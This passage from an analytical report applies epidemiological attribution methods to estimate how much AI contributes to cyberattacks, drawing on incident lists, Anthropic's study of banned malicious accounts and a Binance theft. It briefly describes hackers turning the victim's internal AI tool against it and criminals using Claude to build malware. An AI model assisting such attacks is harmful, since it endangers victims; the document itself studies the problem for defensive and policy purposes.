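Chance also affects the 44% estimate. If the 1,000 attempts are a random sample from a much larger number, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 58%.

### How many attempts there would have been

Both calculations assume that the attackers would have made all 1,000 attempts even without AI. Mansournia and Altman point out a similar assumption in medicine. Without smoking, fewer people would die of lung cancer, so more would live long enough to die of heart disease. Attackers would probably make fewer attempts without the cheap labour that AI provides.

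Suppose that 100 of the 400 AI-assisted attempts would never have been made without AI. The other 900 attempts would have produced 45 successes without AI, at a rate of 5%, so AI accounts for 45 of the 90 actual successes, or 50%. This share doesn't depend on how many of the 60 AI-assisted successes came from the 100 extra attempts, because none of those attempts would have been made without AI.

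Analysts can rarely tell which attempts AI induced, but they make an assumption about this whenever they choose a population (the units they compare with and without AI). Suppose the 1,000 attempts came from 500 criminal groups. The 100 groups with AI made four attempts each, and the other 400 made 1.5 each on average. The groups with AI averaged 0.6 successes each, and the groups without it averaged 0.075. If all 500 groups had succeeded at the lower rate, there would have been 37.5 successes instead of 90, so the fraction attributable to AI is 58%. This comparison attributes all the extra attempts by AI users to AI.

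The population could also consist of potential victims. Suppose the country has 10,000 companies and nobody attacked the same one twice. Criminals broke into 15% of the 400 companies they targeted with AI and 0.31% of the other 9,600, most of which nobody attacked. If every company had faced the lower risk, there would have been about 31 break-ins instead of about 90, so the fraction is 65%.

| Units compared | Attempts implied without AI | Successes expected without AI | Population attributable fraction |
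|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 50 | 44% |
| Attempts, 100 of them induced by AI | 900 | 45 | 50% |
| Attackers | 750 | 37.5 | 58% |
| Potential victims | 625 | 31 | 65% |

Every row uses the same 90 successes and the same 5% success rate without AI, so the results differ only because each comparison implies a different number of attempts without AI. The figure for potential victims is the least believable, because it implies that the companies targeted with AI would otherwise have been no more attractive to criminals than any others. Comparing attackers makes more sense if AI mainly saves them labour. Even then, busy groups may be more likely to adopt AI, in which case 58% is too high.

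The fraction also varies between places. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) gives the example of a gene that causes severe intellectual disability only in people whose diet contains enough phenylalanine. Where everyone eats very little of it, the gene accounts for almost no disability. Similarly, AI-written phishing emails might account for many break-ins in an industry where employees log in with just a password, but very few in one where employees also need a physical key.

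### When attackers take up AI during the year

If the risk ratio stays at 3 while the share of attempts using AI rises from 20% in January to 60% in December, the population attributable fraction rises from 29% to 55%. An annual figure of 44% would therefore be out of date by the time the analyst published it.

A group that starts using AI in June is also hard to classify. Labeling it an AI user for the whole year would attribute to AI the break-ins it carried out before it had AI. Hospital researchers have the same problem with infections that patients catch on the ward. *Handling time-dependent exposures and confounders when estimating attributable fractions* (Steen, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2022) illustrates one solution with six imaginary patients, two of whom catch an infection. The method follows each of the two until the day of infection, then uses the patients who are still uninfected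 and in hospital to stand in for them. Four such patients remain after the first infection, each counted as 1.25 patients, and two remain after the second, each counted as 1.875. Adding up the weighted deaths gives an estimate of 4.125 deaths among the six by the end of the week if nobody had been infected.

An analyst could likewise count the criminal group's first five months as work without AI, then use groups that still had no AI to estimate what it would have done without AI after that. But it is difficult to find groups that are similar enough. *The population-attributable fraction for time-dependent exposures using dynamic prediction and landmarking* (2019) notes that patients who stay longer in intensive care are often sicker and also have more time to catch an infection. Similarly, attackers who fail with their usual tools may keep trying and eventually turn to AI. AI would then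 be used mostly on difficult targets and would look less effective than it is. AI could also look more effective than it is, because a group that police shut down in March cannot take up AI in June, so the AI users will include more of the groups that are good at avoiding arrest. Steen and colleagues describe ways of adjusting the weights for differences that develop over time, but these require a record of the differences at each stage.

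AI may also have brought some attacks forward without adding any. Greenland and Robins imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 develop leukaemia, where 18 cases would be expected without the radiation. Two explanations fit these counts equally well. The radiation might have caused six new cases and had no effect on the rest. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 soldiers, although only six would have stayed free of leukaemia for the full 20 years without it.

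In the break-in example, AI accounts for 40 extra successes within the year, but it may also have made some or all of the other 20 AI-assisted successes happen sooner. Where timing matters, Greenland and Robins recommend measuring it directly, for instance as years of life lost. For attacks, analysts could measure how much sooner break-ins follow the announcement of a software flaw, since that interval is the time defenders have to fix it.

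### From counts to losses

The same formula works for financial losses if O is the total loss and E is the loss expected without AI. If every break-in in the example costs $100,000, the total loss is $9 million, the expected loss is $5 million and the fraction is still 44%.

Now suppose that one of the AI-assisted break-ins costs $50 million, which brings the total to $58.9 million. Attempts without AI still cost victims an average of $5,000 each, so the expected loss from 1,000 attempts without AI is $5 million, and AI accounts for 92% of the losses. If the $50 million break-in had instead been one of the 30 without AI, that average would be about $88,000. The expected loss would then be $88 million, more than the actual total, and the fraction would be −50%. A single attack can reverse the conclusion, even though the fraction based on counts is 44% in both cases.

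Miettinen's formula gives less extreme results if the analyst assumes that AI triples the chance of success for large and small thefts alike and doesn't change the loss from each successful theft. pc is then the share of losses that came from AI-assisted attacks, and two thirds of that share is attributable to AI.

| | Large loss with AI | Large loss without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing average losses per attempt | 92% | −50% |
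| Miettinen's formula, weighted by loss | 63% | 7% |

The large loss still dominates. It is safer to report the fraction with and without the largest attack, alongside the fraction based on counts.

In real data, AI's share also differs between counts and losses. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), as reported by the news site PPC Land, 22,364 of about 1 million internet crime complaints in 2025 referred to AI, or 2.2%. They made up $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses, or 4.3%. The higher share of losses may reflect the kind of fraud for which criminals use AI, rather than AI making frauds costlier. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment scams. That is 71%, compared with about 41% for investment scams among all losses.

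### Common mistakes

#### Treating use as cause

The FBI's figures are shares of crimes in which AI played some part, so they correspond to pc. With a risk ratio of 3, AI would account for 2.9% of the reported losses instead of 4.3%. The FBI also warned that its AI figures may be too low, and victims often cannot tell whether a criminal used AI.

The share of successful attacks that used AI is normally the most that AI could account for. AI accounts for that whole share only if every one of those attacks would have failed or never happened without it. Suppose 60% of successful attacks used AI, and AI led to no extra attempts. If AI doubled the chance of success, it accounts for 30% of successful attacks. If it made no difference to success, it accounts for none. AI can account for more than the share that used it if it also helps attackers who don't use it themselves, for example because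 they buy a tool that someone else built with AI.

The fraction also depends on what counts as using AI. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2007) notes that counting being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could produce a fraction of 100%. Broadening the definition of exposure raises the fraction as long as the people added have a higher risk than those left unexposed. Suppose 200 of the 600 attackers "without AI" in the example had used it to translate messages, and 14 of these 200 succeeded, compared with 16 of the other 400. Counting these 200 as AI users lowers the success rate without AI to 4% and raises the population attributable fraction from 44% to 56%.

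#### Expecting the causes to add up to 100%

Even if AI accounts for 44% of break-ins, other causes can account for more than 56%. If a break-in needed both AI and a stolen password, removing either would have prevented it, so it counts towards the fractions for both.

Benichou (2007), in *Biostatistics and epidemiology*, gives an example with two risk factors that each multiply the risk of a disease by nine. Suppose that among 100 people with both factors, 100 with only the first, 100 with only the second and 100 with neither, 81, 9, 9 and 1 fall ill respectively, for a total of 100 cases. Removing either factor alone would leave 20 cases, so each accounts for 80%. Removing both would leave four, so together they account for 96%, even though their separate shares add up to 160%. Removing either factor first would prevent 80 cases, and then removing the other would prevent only 16 more.

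Saracci and Vineis (2007) write in *Disease proportions attributable to environment* that if scientists knew every cause of a disease, and some of the causes worked together, the fractions attributable to each cause would have to add up to more than 100%. The fractions for interchangeable AI models instead add up to less than the fraction for all the models combined, because attackers without access to one model can switch to another.

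#### Putting an adjusted risk ratio into Levin's formula

Suppose the AI users in the example are more skilled than the others, and adjusting for skill reduces the risk ratio from 3 to 2. Miettinen's formula gives 2/3 × 1/2, or 33%. Levin's gives 0.4/1.4, or 29%, which is wrong. A risk ratio of 2 means the AI users would have succeeded 7.5% of the time without AI, but Levin's formula uses the less skilled attackers' 5% rate for them.

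Flegal's *Bias in calculation of attributable fractions using relative risks from non-smokers only* quotes Rockhill and colleagues, who called this "probably the most common error" in calculating these fractions. It can make the estimate too high or too low. In one of Flegal's invented examples, overweight people smoke less than others, and Levin's formula attributes 9.1% of deaths to being overweight when the true figure is 7.4%. In an invented case from *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), people with high blood pressure exercise less than others, and the formula gives 18.4% when the true figure is 20%.

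Researchers often use Levin's formula because they can find p but not pc. Ferguson and colleagues calculate pc from p and the unadjusted risk ratio, as p × RR / (1 + p(RR − 1)), and then put the adjusted ratio into Miettinen's formula. In the example, pc is 0.4 × 3 / 1.8, or 67%, which matches the table. This method is exact only if AI multiplies the chance of success by the same amount for skilled and unskilled attackers. Otherwise, the analyst needs the risk ratio for the mix of attackers who use AI.

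### Why a policy would not achieve the same reduction

Even with a population attributable fraction of 44%, a policy against misuse would prevent fewer than 44% of break-ins, because no policy would take AI away from every attacker. Mansournia and Altman recommend the generalised impact fraction, which compares the present level of exposure with a lower but realistic one. If a policy removed AI from half of the 400 AI-assisted attempts, and the attackers still made those attempts without it, successes would fall from 90 to 70, a reduction of 22%. If half of the attackers who lost access switched to an equally good model, the reduction would be 11%.

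Levine argues that the fraction has no practical meaning as a preventable share unless someone can name an intervention that would prevent that share. In Levine's obesity example, persuading people to eat less and exercise more would affect deaths very differently from widespread liposuction, even if both removed the same amount of excess weight. With AI, banning known criminals' accounts would likewise have different effects from withdrawing a model from the market. Banned criminals might hire someone more skilled, while withdrawing the model would take it away from defenders too.

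A policy can also prevent more attacks than the fraction suggests. If companies adopted a login system that halved the success rate of every attempt, they would prevent 45 of the 90 break-ins. Removing AI from all 400 attempts would prevent 40. The login system also wouldn't require controlling who has access to AI.

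## Judging whether AI was necessary to one particular attack

In the break-in example, attempts succeeded 15% of the time with AI and 5% without it, so the attributable fraction among the AI-assisted successes was 67%. For any one of the 60 companies that AI-assisted criminals broke into, the chance that the break-in would have failed without AI is also 67%, but only if AI never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked.

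This company is asking about the probability of necessity, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined in 1999. It is the probability that an attack that used AI and succeeded would have failed, or never happened, without AI. Victims need this probability when they look back at an attack. Pearl also defined the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that an attempt that failed without AI would have succeeded with it. Someone worried about criminals who have not yet started using AI needs this probability instead.

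### Why success rates leave the answer open

Suppose 15 of 100 AI-assisted attempts succeed, and five of the 100 would have succeeded without AI. Nobody can observe which five, and some of them may be among the 85 that failed.

| Attempts that | AI never hinders | AI sometimes hinders | AI hinders as often as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed with or without AI | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Succeed only with AI | 10 | 13 | 15 |
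| Succeed only without AI | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Fail either way | 85 | 82 | 80 |
| Probability of necessity | 67% | 87% | 100% |

Every column has 15 successes with AI and five without, so even a perfect randomised trial could not tell them apart. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the limits that the two success rates do impose when there is no confounding, which here means that the AI users really would have succeeded 5% of the time without AI:

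Lower bound = max(0, 1 − P0/P1)

Upper bound = min(1, (1 − P0)/P1)

The lower bound is 67% because at most five of the 15 successes could have happened without AI, which leaves at least 10 that needed it. The upper bound is 100% because 95 of the 100 attempts would have failed without AI, and those 95 could include all 15 successes. The upper bound falls below 100% only when attacks succeed often. With P1 at 90% and P0 at 60%, only 40 of 100 attempts would have failed without AI, so AI was necessary to at most 40 of the 90 successes and the range is 33% to 44%.

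The lower bound exceeds 50% whenever the risk ratio is above 2, which is why courts have often used a ratio above 2 as a test of "more probable than not". The true probability may lie well above the lower bound, so a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 50%.

The probability of sufficiency is much lower in this example. Of the 95 attempts that would fail without AI, between 10 and 15 (11 to 16%) would succeed with it. AI was therefore probably necessary to any given success, but most criminals who failed without it would also have failed with it.

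### Attacks that AI spoils

At a conference in November 2026, Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, described several ways AI hinders attackers. Coker (2026), in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, reports that Proofpoint frequently finds AI-written malware that doesn't work. The fraud group TA4903 used to send sophisticated emails impersonating US government bodies. Since it began using AI, the text often doesn't match the subject line or the attachment, and some emails have no text at all. The group's AI-built websites also resemble one another, which makes them easier to recognise. In another campaign, attackers used language models to write code exploiting browser flaws, and the code's faulty behaviour was easy for defenders to spot.

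Larson called the idea that AI automatically improves attackers "marketing nonsense", but accepted that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. These examples make it hard to assume that AI never hinders an attack. They don't show how often AI made an attack fail, since some of those emails and programs might have failed without it. Larson also said that AI is "only as good as its operator", so the assumption may be reasonable only if the group is careful.

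If the success rates stay the same, the more attacks AI spoils, the more likely it is to have been necessary to those that succeeded. For example, if it spoiled three of the five attempts that would have worked by hand, it must have made 13 others succeed to bring the total to 15. But evidence like Larson's is a reason to lower the estimate of P1. If AI cut a group's success rate from 5% to 4%, the attributable fraction would be −25%, while the probability of necessity could be anything from zero to 100%. The group would have done better overall without AI, but AI might still have been necessary to one particular success.

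A milder assumption is that the attempts that succeed with AI are at least as likely as the average attempt to succeed without it. This is usually plausible, because a company with poor defences is an easier target with or without AI. At least 5% of the 15 successes would then have happened anyway, so the range narrows to 67–95%. If success with AI were unrelated to success without it, the probability that AI was necessary would be exactly 95%. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) derives exact estimates by assuming either no hindrance or independence, and warns that both assumptions may not hold in practice.

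### What else can narrow the range

Investigators usually know more about an attack than the fact that it used AI. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how to use such details to narrow the bounds. Suppose that 10 of the 100 attempts were against companies with an unpatched server (one without the latest security fixes). Of these 10, eight succeeded with AI and four would have succeeded without it. Of the other 90, seven succeeded with AI and one would have succeeded without it. The totals are still 15 with AI and five without it.

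The probability of necessity is between 50% and 75% for a victim with an unpatched server, and at least 86% for any other victim. The average over all 15 successes is now between 67% and 87%, instead of between 67% and 100%, but an investigator who knows whether the victim had an unpatched server should use the range for that type of victim.

Combining a trial with records of what people chose to do can help even more. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, which gives an attributable fraction of 12.5%. Outside the trial, where patients chose whether to take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users died and 28 of every 1,000 non-users. At the trial's death rate without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those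 deaths, so both of the users who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

Combining the two kinds of data works only if the trial's patients come from the same population as everyone else. Volunteers in a study of AI-assisted hacking may have little in common with a ransomware gang, so the combined data could give a precise but wrong answer.

### Attacks that AI only made sooner

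AI may make an attack happen earlier without increasing the total number of attacks, just as radiation may have made leukaemia occur earlier in Greenland and Robins's example. A probability of necessity therefore needs a date, just as P1 and P0 need a period. If criminals used AI to break into a company on 1 March and would have managed it without AI on 1 June, AI was necessary for a break-in by the end of March but not for one by the end of the year.

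How much the three months matter depends on what would have changed during them. If the company was going to replace the vulnerable server in April, the criminals would have been too late without AI, so AI was necessary to the attack. If there was a 40% chance of the company replacing it, the probability of necessity for the year is 40%. If nothing was going to change, the criminals would have taken the same money in June, and the extra harm is the cost of losing it three months earlier. If they had stolen medical records instead, the extra harm would be that strangers had the records for three more months.

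Speed can also increase the number of attacks. If AI halves the time a group needs for each break-in, the group might get through ten targets in a year instead of five. AI would then account for half of that year's total, even if the group might eventually have reached all ten without it. An estimate of how long an attack would have taken without AI is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer about whether AI was necessary, and investigators may find it easier to defend.

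### When either of two causes would have been enough

A company has left a server unpatched, so criminals can get in by an old and widely known method. They also have an AI model that can find another way in. Without the model, they would have used the old method, and if the company had patched the server, they would have used the model. The probability of necessity is therefore zero for both the model and the unpatched server, even though the break-in would have failed if the criminals had had neither.

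In such a case, it helps to find out which route the criminals took. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are too crude for events with several stages, where the steps between cause and effect also matter. If the logs show that the criminals came in through the unpatched server and never used the model, it would be strange to say that AI caused the break-in. Still, patching the server would not have prevented it.

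More often, an attack needs both causes. Each then has a 100% probability of necessity, which is correct but doesn't help divide the blame between them.

#### Dividing the responsibility

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, propose a way to divide responsibility between two causes so that the shares add up to 100%. Their main example is a worker who smoked, was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. The risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever prevents cancer, the separate probabilities of necessity are 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos.

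Luo and colleagues give smoking or asbestos full responsibility if it alone caused the worker's cancer. They give each half if the cancer needed both or if either would have been enough, and give neither any if the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Since nobody knows which case applies to a particular worker, they average over the possibilities. Smoking gets 51.77% of the responsibility, asbestos gets 45.57%, and background causes get the remaining 2.66%.

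The same calculation works for a break-in. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time if the attacker has no AI and the server is patched, 3% with AI alone, 4% with an unpatched server alone and 16% with both. For a successful attack with both, the possibilities are:

| What the break-in needed | Share of such attacks | AI's responsibility | Unpatched server's responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
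| Both | 63–75% | 50% | 50% |
| AI only | 0–13% | 100% | 0% |
| Unpatched server only | 6–19% | 0% | 100% |
| Either one | 0–13% | 50% | 50% |
| Neither | 6% | 0% | 0% |

AI's average share is (16 + 3 − 4 − 1) / (2 × 16), or 44%. The unpatched server's is (16 + 4 − 3 − 1) / (2 × 16), or 50%, and the remaining 6% goes to the background. The success rates don't determine the exact mix of cases, but every mix consistent with them gives the same average shares. Each additional case in which either cause was enough implies one more that needed both, one fewer that needed only AI and one fewer that needed only the server. AI gains a half share in each of two cases and loses a full share in another, so its average doesn't change. For two causes, this rule gives the same shares as the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that some risk models also use.

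The equal split is a judgement about fairness, which data cannot confirm. When Luo and colleagues tried a rule that was harsher on workplace hazards, asbestos's share rose to 56–57% and smoking's fell to 40–41%. The method also assumes that neither cause affects the other, which is doubtful for attacks because criminals can use AI to search for unpatched servers.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the hackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September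 they posed as recruiters and got a second engineer to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026).

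People soon disagreed about AI's part in the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterward that AI was making hacking "so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) blamed the staff's "vibe coding", or writing software by telling an AI what you want.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, took another view in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. In Segal's view, the new element was that the hackers turned the victim's own AI against it. The other steps relied on familiar methods: a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. Segal said that "none of it required a model."

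Segal's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks the hackers needed AI of their own, because criminals were posing as recruiters and planting malware long before generative AI. The hackers may still have used AI for these steps, for instance to write the recruiter's messages, without needing it. But the argument doesn't settle whether they needed Binance's tool on 20 October. If that step was impossible without AI, the whole theft depended on AI, even if every other step was possible without it.

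The question is whether the hackers would have succeeded if Binance's internal tool had been out of their reach and everything else had been the same. They had already recovered from losing one computer and had spent months getting into another, so they would probably have looked for a different way to reach the two developers. But a longer search would have given Binance more chances to catch them, as it had in June. Suppose there was a 30% chance that they had another route ready, and otherwise a 40% chance that they would have found one before Binance stopped them. Their chance of succeeding without the tool would then be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%, and the tool's probability of necessity would be 42%. Both inputs are invented, but investigators could look for evidence on each.

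The tool's logs should be the most informative evidence, because they may show what the hackers asked it to do and what access it had. If the engineer's own account could already reach the developers' computers, the tool probably just saved time. If the tool had access that the engineer lacked, it is much more likely that the hackers needed it. Weeks of failed attempts to reach the same two computers before 20 October would also suggest that the tool was necessary, while working passwords that the hackers had already collected but never had to use would suggest that it wasn't.

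Binance could also test this directly by giving several teams of security testers a copy of its network as it was on 19 October, with control of the same engineer's computer, and letting only half of the teams use the AI tool. The share of teams in each group that reached the developers' systems, and how long they took, would give a rough P1 and P0 for that step. But the testers might be more or less skilled than the hackers, and they would know what to look for.

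If the tool played no part in any other step, knowing whether it was necessary on 20 October would largely establish whether it was necessary to the theft as a whole. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows more generally that partial knowledge of how causes connect can narrow the bounds on the probability of necessity. For now, the sequence of events comes from Binance's preliminary report, which is still subject to independent review, as Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out.

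The answer may be different for Binance's adoption of AI as a whole. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that the company's co-chief executive said in late November that it had loosened some staff permissions during the year's push to use AI. If the overly broad permission on Segal's list was one of these, the theft may have depended on the AI push even if the hackers could have carried it out without the AI tool. Binance plans to have three outside security companies audit it, which could check when and why it granted that permission.

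## What incident records show about attackers' use of AI

Nobody has a record of real attacks like the one assumed in the break-in example, which covered every attempt, whether it succeeded, and whether the criminals used AI. Analysts have to work with lists of published cases, AI companies' files on the misuse of their own models, and surveys of data breaches. The formulas need the risk ratio and either p (the share of attempts that use AI) or pc (the share of successful attacks that used it), and none of these sources supplies both.

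### Lists of published cases

The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists cyberattacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or may well have, with a grade for the strength of the evidence that they did. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries: five from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Miessler (2026), who writes a security newsletter, created the site to find out how much attackers use AI, and admits in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* that it misses some attacks and gets others wrong.

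| Grade | Entries | Evidence of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states it, with evidence such as company logs or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks AI-written |
| Suspected | 33 | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

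Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers, so at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases do not. The AI company is often the only party that can see what the attackers typed, so the lack of a second publisher is a less serious weakness than it seems. But without one, outsiders cannot check most of the confirmed cases for themselves.

The entries include some failed attempts, such as the calls in which criminals imitated the chief executives of Ferrari and LastPass. All five entries for February 2024 are state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI named in a single announcement. AI does more of the work in recent cases. It ran at least part of the attack in none of the 27 reports from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 and 79 of the 177 from 2026. As with GTG-1002, these figures measure how much of the work AI did, not how much difference it made.

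The list leaves out attacks that nobody wrote up and, by design, all attacks without AI, so an analyst cannot use it to calculate p, pc or a risk ratio. It does give a rough minimum for the number of AI-assisted attacks and is a good source of cases to study more closely.

Two public databases cover AI harms of every kind, from car crashes to fraud. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, where volunteers submit reports and human editors check them. They counted 9,218 incidents in the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. The OECD uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. If articles about the same attack appear more than four days apart, the monitor may count them as separate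 events.

A single entry in these databases can cover several attacks or a general trend. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is one entry for Anthropic's entire study of 832 banned accounts. Its AI-generated summary adds a claim that is not among the study's findings, that the trend contributed to major hacks in the cryptocurrency sector. The OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026) combines several attacks, including the hacking of hundreds of devices. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

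News coverage also determines which cases enter incident databases. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) notes that the AI Incident Database over-represents events that grab attention or fit current debates. In analysing the database's entries, Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if the AI's behaviour is directly linked to the harm. This rule is sensible, but an event can meet it even if the harm would have happened without the AI.

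### Anthropic's banned accounts

AI companies can see attackers' requests, including those that never led to an attack anyone noticed. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched its actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. Of the account holders, 69% had used Claude to develop malware or other attack capabilities, but only 6.5% had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network they had broken into.

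The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify. It leaves out people who used another company's model, ran an open model on their own computers or hid what they were doing. Everyone in it used AI, so it has no comparison group. It is most useful as evidence of which steps attackers use AI for.

#### A score of concern

Guru and colleagues also gave each actor an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. It adds together ratings of how threatening the actor appears, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the harm the actor did or could have done. Security analysts often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact instead, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Under ARiES, someone who has used Claude to build working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, which makes sense if the aim is to decide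 whom to investigate first.

However, an additive score cannot replace a counterfactual estimate. In the invented example below, each component makes up at most a third of the total.

| | Threat | Model's contribution | Impact | Score | P1 | P0 | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced group | 30 | 15 | 30 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Novice | 5 | 30 | 10 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 90% |

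Defenders should probably worry more about the experienced group, and the score reflects that. But AI made more difference to the novice, raising the chance of success by nine percentage points, compared with five for the group. The score's component for the model's contribution doesn't measure this difference either, because it describes what Claude did for the actor, while P0 depends on what the actor could have done with other tools.

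#### The rise from 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues found that the share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the increase.

A change in who gets banned could also raise the share of banned accounts at medium risk or higher. Suppose that Anthropic banned 300 accounts in the first half-year, 100 of them at medium risk or higher. If new safeguards then turned away many low-risk users before they did enough to earn a ban, the low-risk accounts might fall from 200 to 78. The share at medium risk or higher would rise from 33% to 56% with no additional dangerous users. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Guru and colleagues say that the number of actors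 is growing. The actors' requests also changed. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while use for phishing fell by 8.6%. In a short summary of the study, Anthropic more cautiously describes the results as "consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat.

Most of the increase was probably from low to medium risk. Verizon analysed 793 actors from 11 of the same 12 months and reported that less than 1% were at high or critical risk. But it describes the rating somewhat differently, so the categories may not match exactly.

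### Surveys of breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, using data from almost a hundred organisations. Verizon counts a breach only when someone without authorisation definitely obtained data, so these attacks all succeeded. They include attacks with and without AI, but Verizon does not report how many involved AI. Its findings about attackers' use of AI come instead from the 793 Anthropic accounts.

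Verizon used those accounts to examine whether attackers were doing anything unusual with AI. For each technique, it counted the known hacking tools and malicious programs that already used it. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. This suggests that substitutes for AI usually existed, which is a reason not to assume that P0 is close to zero. But a novice may be unable to find, adapt or operate these programs, so the count is better evidence about what skilled attackers could have done without AI.

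Verizon also noted that phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet the share of breaches that began with phishing has barely changed in recent years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations. That is possible, but a stable share is weak evidence for it, because the share would also stay the same if AI doubled the number of break-ins by every route. The number of phishing breaches would be more informative if the same organisations supplied data every year, but they don't.

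An IBM survey comes closer to measuring pc, the share of attacks in which the attackers used AI. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM studied 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 and found that attackers used AI in one in four. If the risk ratio is 3, AI accounts for 0.25 × 2/3, or 17%, of those breaches. If the ratio is 1.2, the share is 4%. The sample included only breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, so neither estimate covers the largest thefts.

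Miessler's list has 80 entries for 2025, equal to about 0.4% of Verizon's breaches from roughly the same period, compared with 25% in IBM's survey. Most of that gap probably reflects how few attacks anyone writes about publicly, so it would be a mistake to estimate pc by dividing Miessler's list by Verizon's total. IBM's figure, in turn, depends on whether the victims could tell that the attackers had used AI.

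### Why rising counts are hard to interpret

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a count of AI incidents combines three things: how much people use AI, how often its use leads to harm, and how much of that harm gets reported. For attacks, this can be written as:

Recorded incidents = AI-assisted attempts × harmful incidents per attempt × share recorded

At the pace of its first 321 days, 2026 would end with about 201 entries on Miessler's list, 2.5 times as many as 2025. This could happen without any attempt being more likely to do harm than before, if criminals made twice as many AI-assisted attempts and the share recorded rose by a quarter, say from 4% to 5%. If attempts instead tripled and the share recorded stayed the same, each attempt would be 17% less likely to do harm. The count alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or to rule out that AI-assisted attempts are becoming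 more harmful.

The share of AI-assisted attacks that gets recorded could also fall. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that public knowledge of these attacks depends on a few fragile sources, including occasional reports from security firms. If attackers moved from Claude to open models on their own computers, Anthropic could no longer observe them. The number of recorded incidents might then drop while the real number rose.

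#### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues' framework starts with a question of the form "Among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many harmful events happened in this period?" The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events and the number of opportunities in two successive periods. Mengesha and colleagues call the opportunities "exposure", a term that covers more than an attacker's use of AI.

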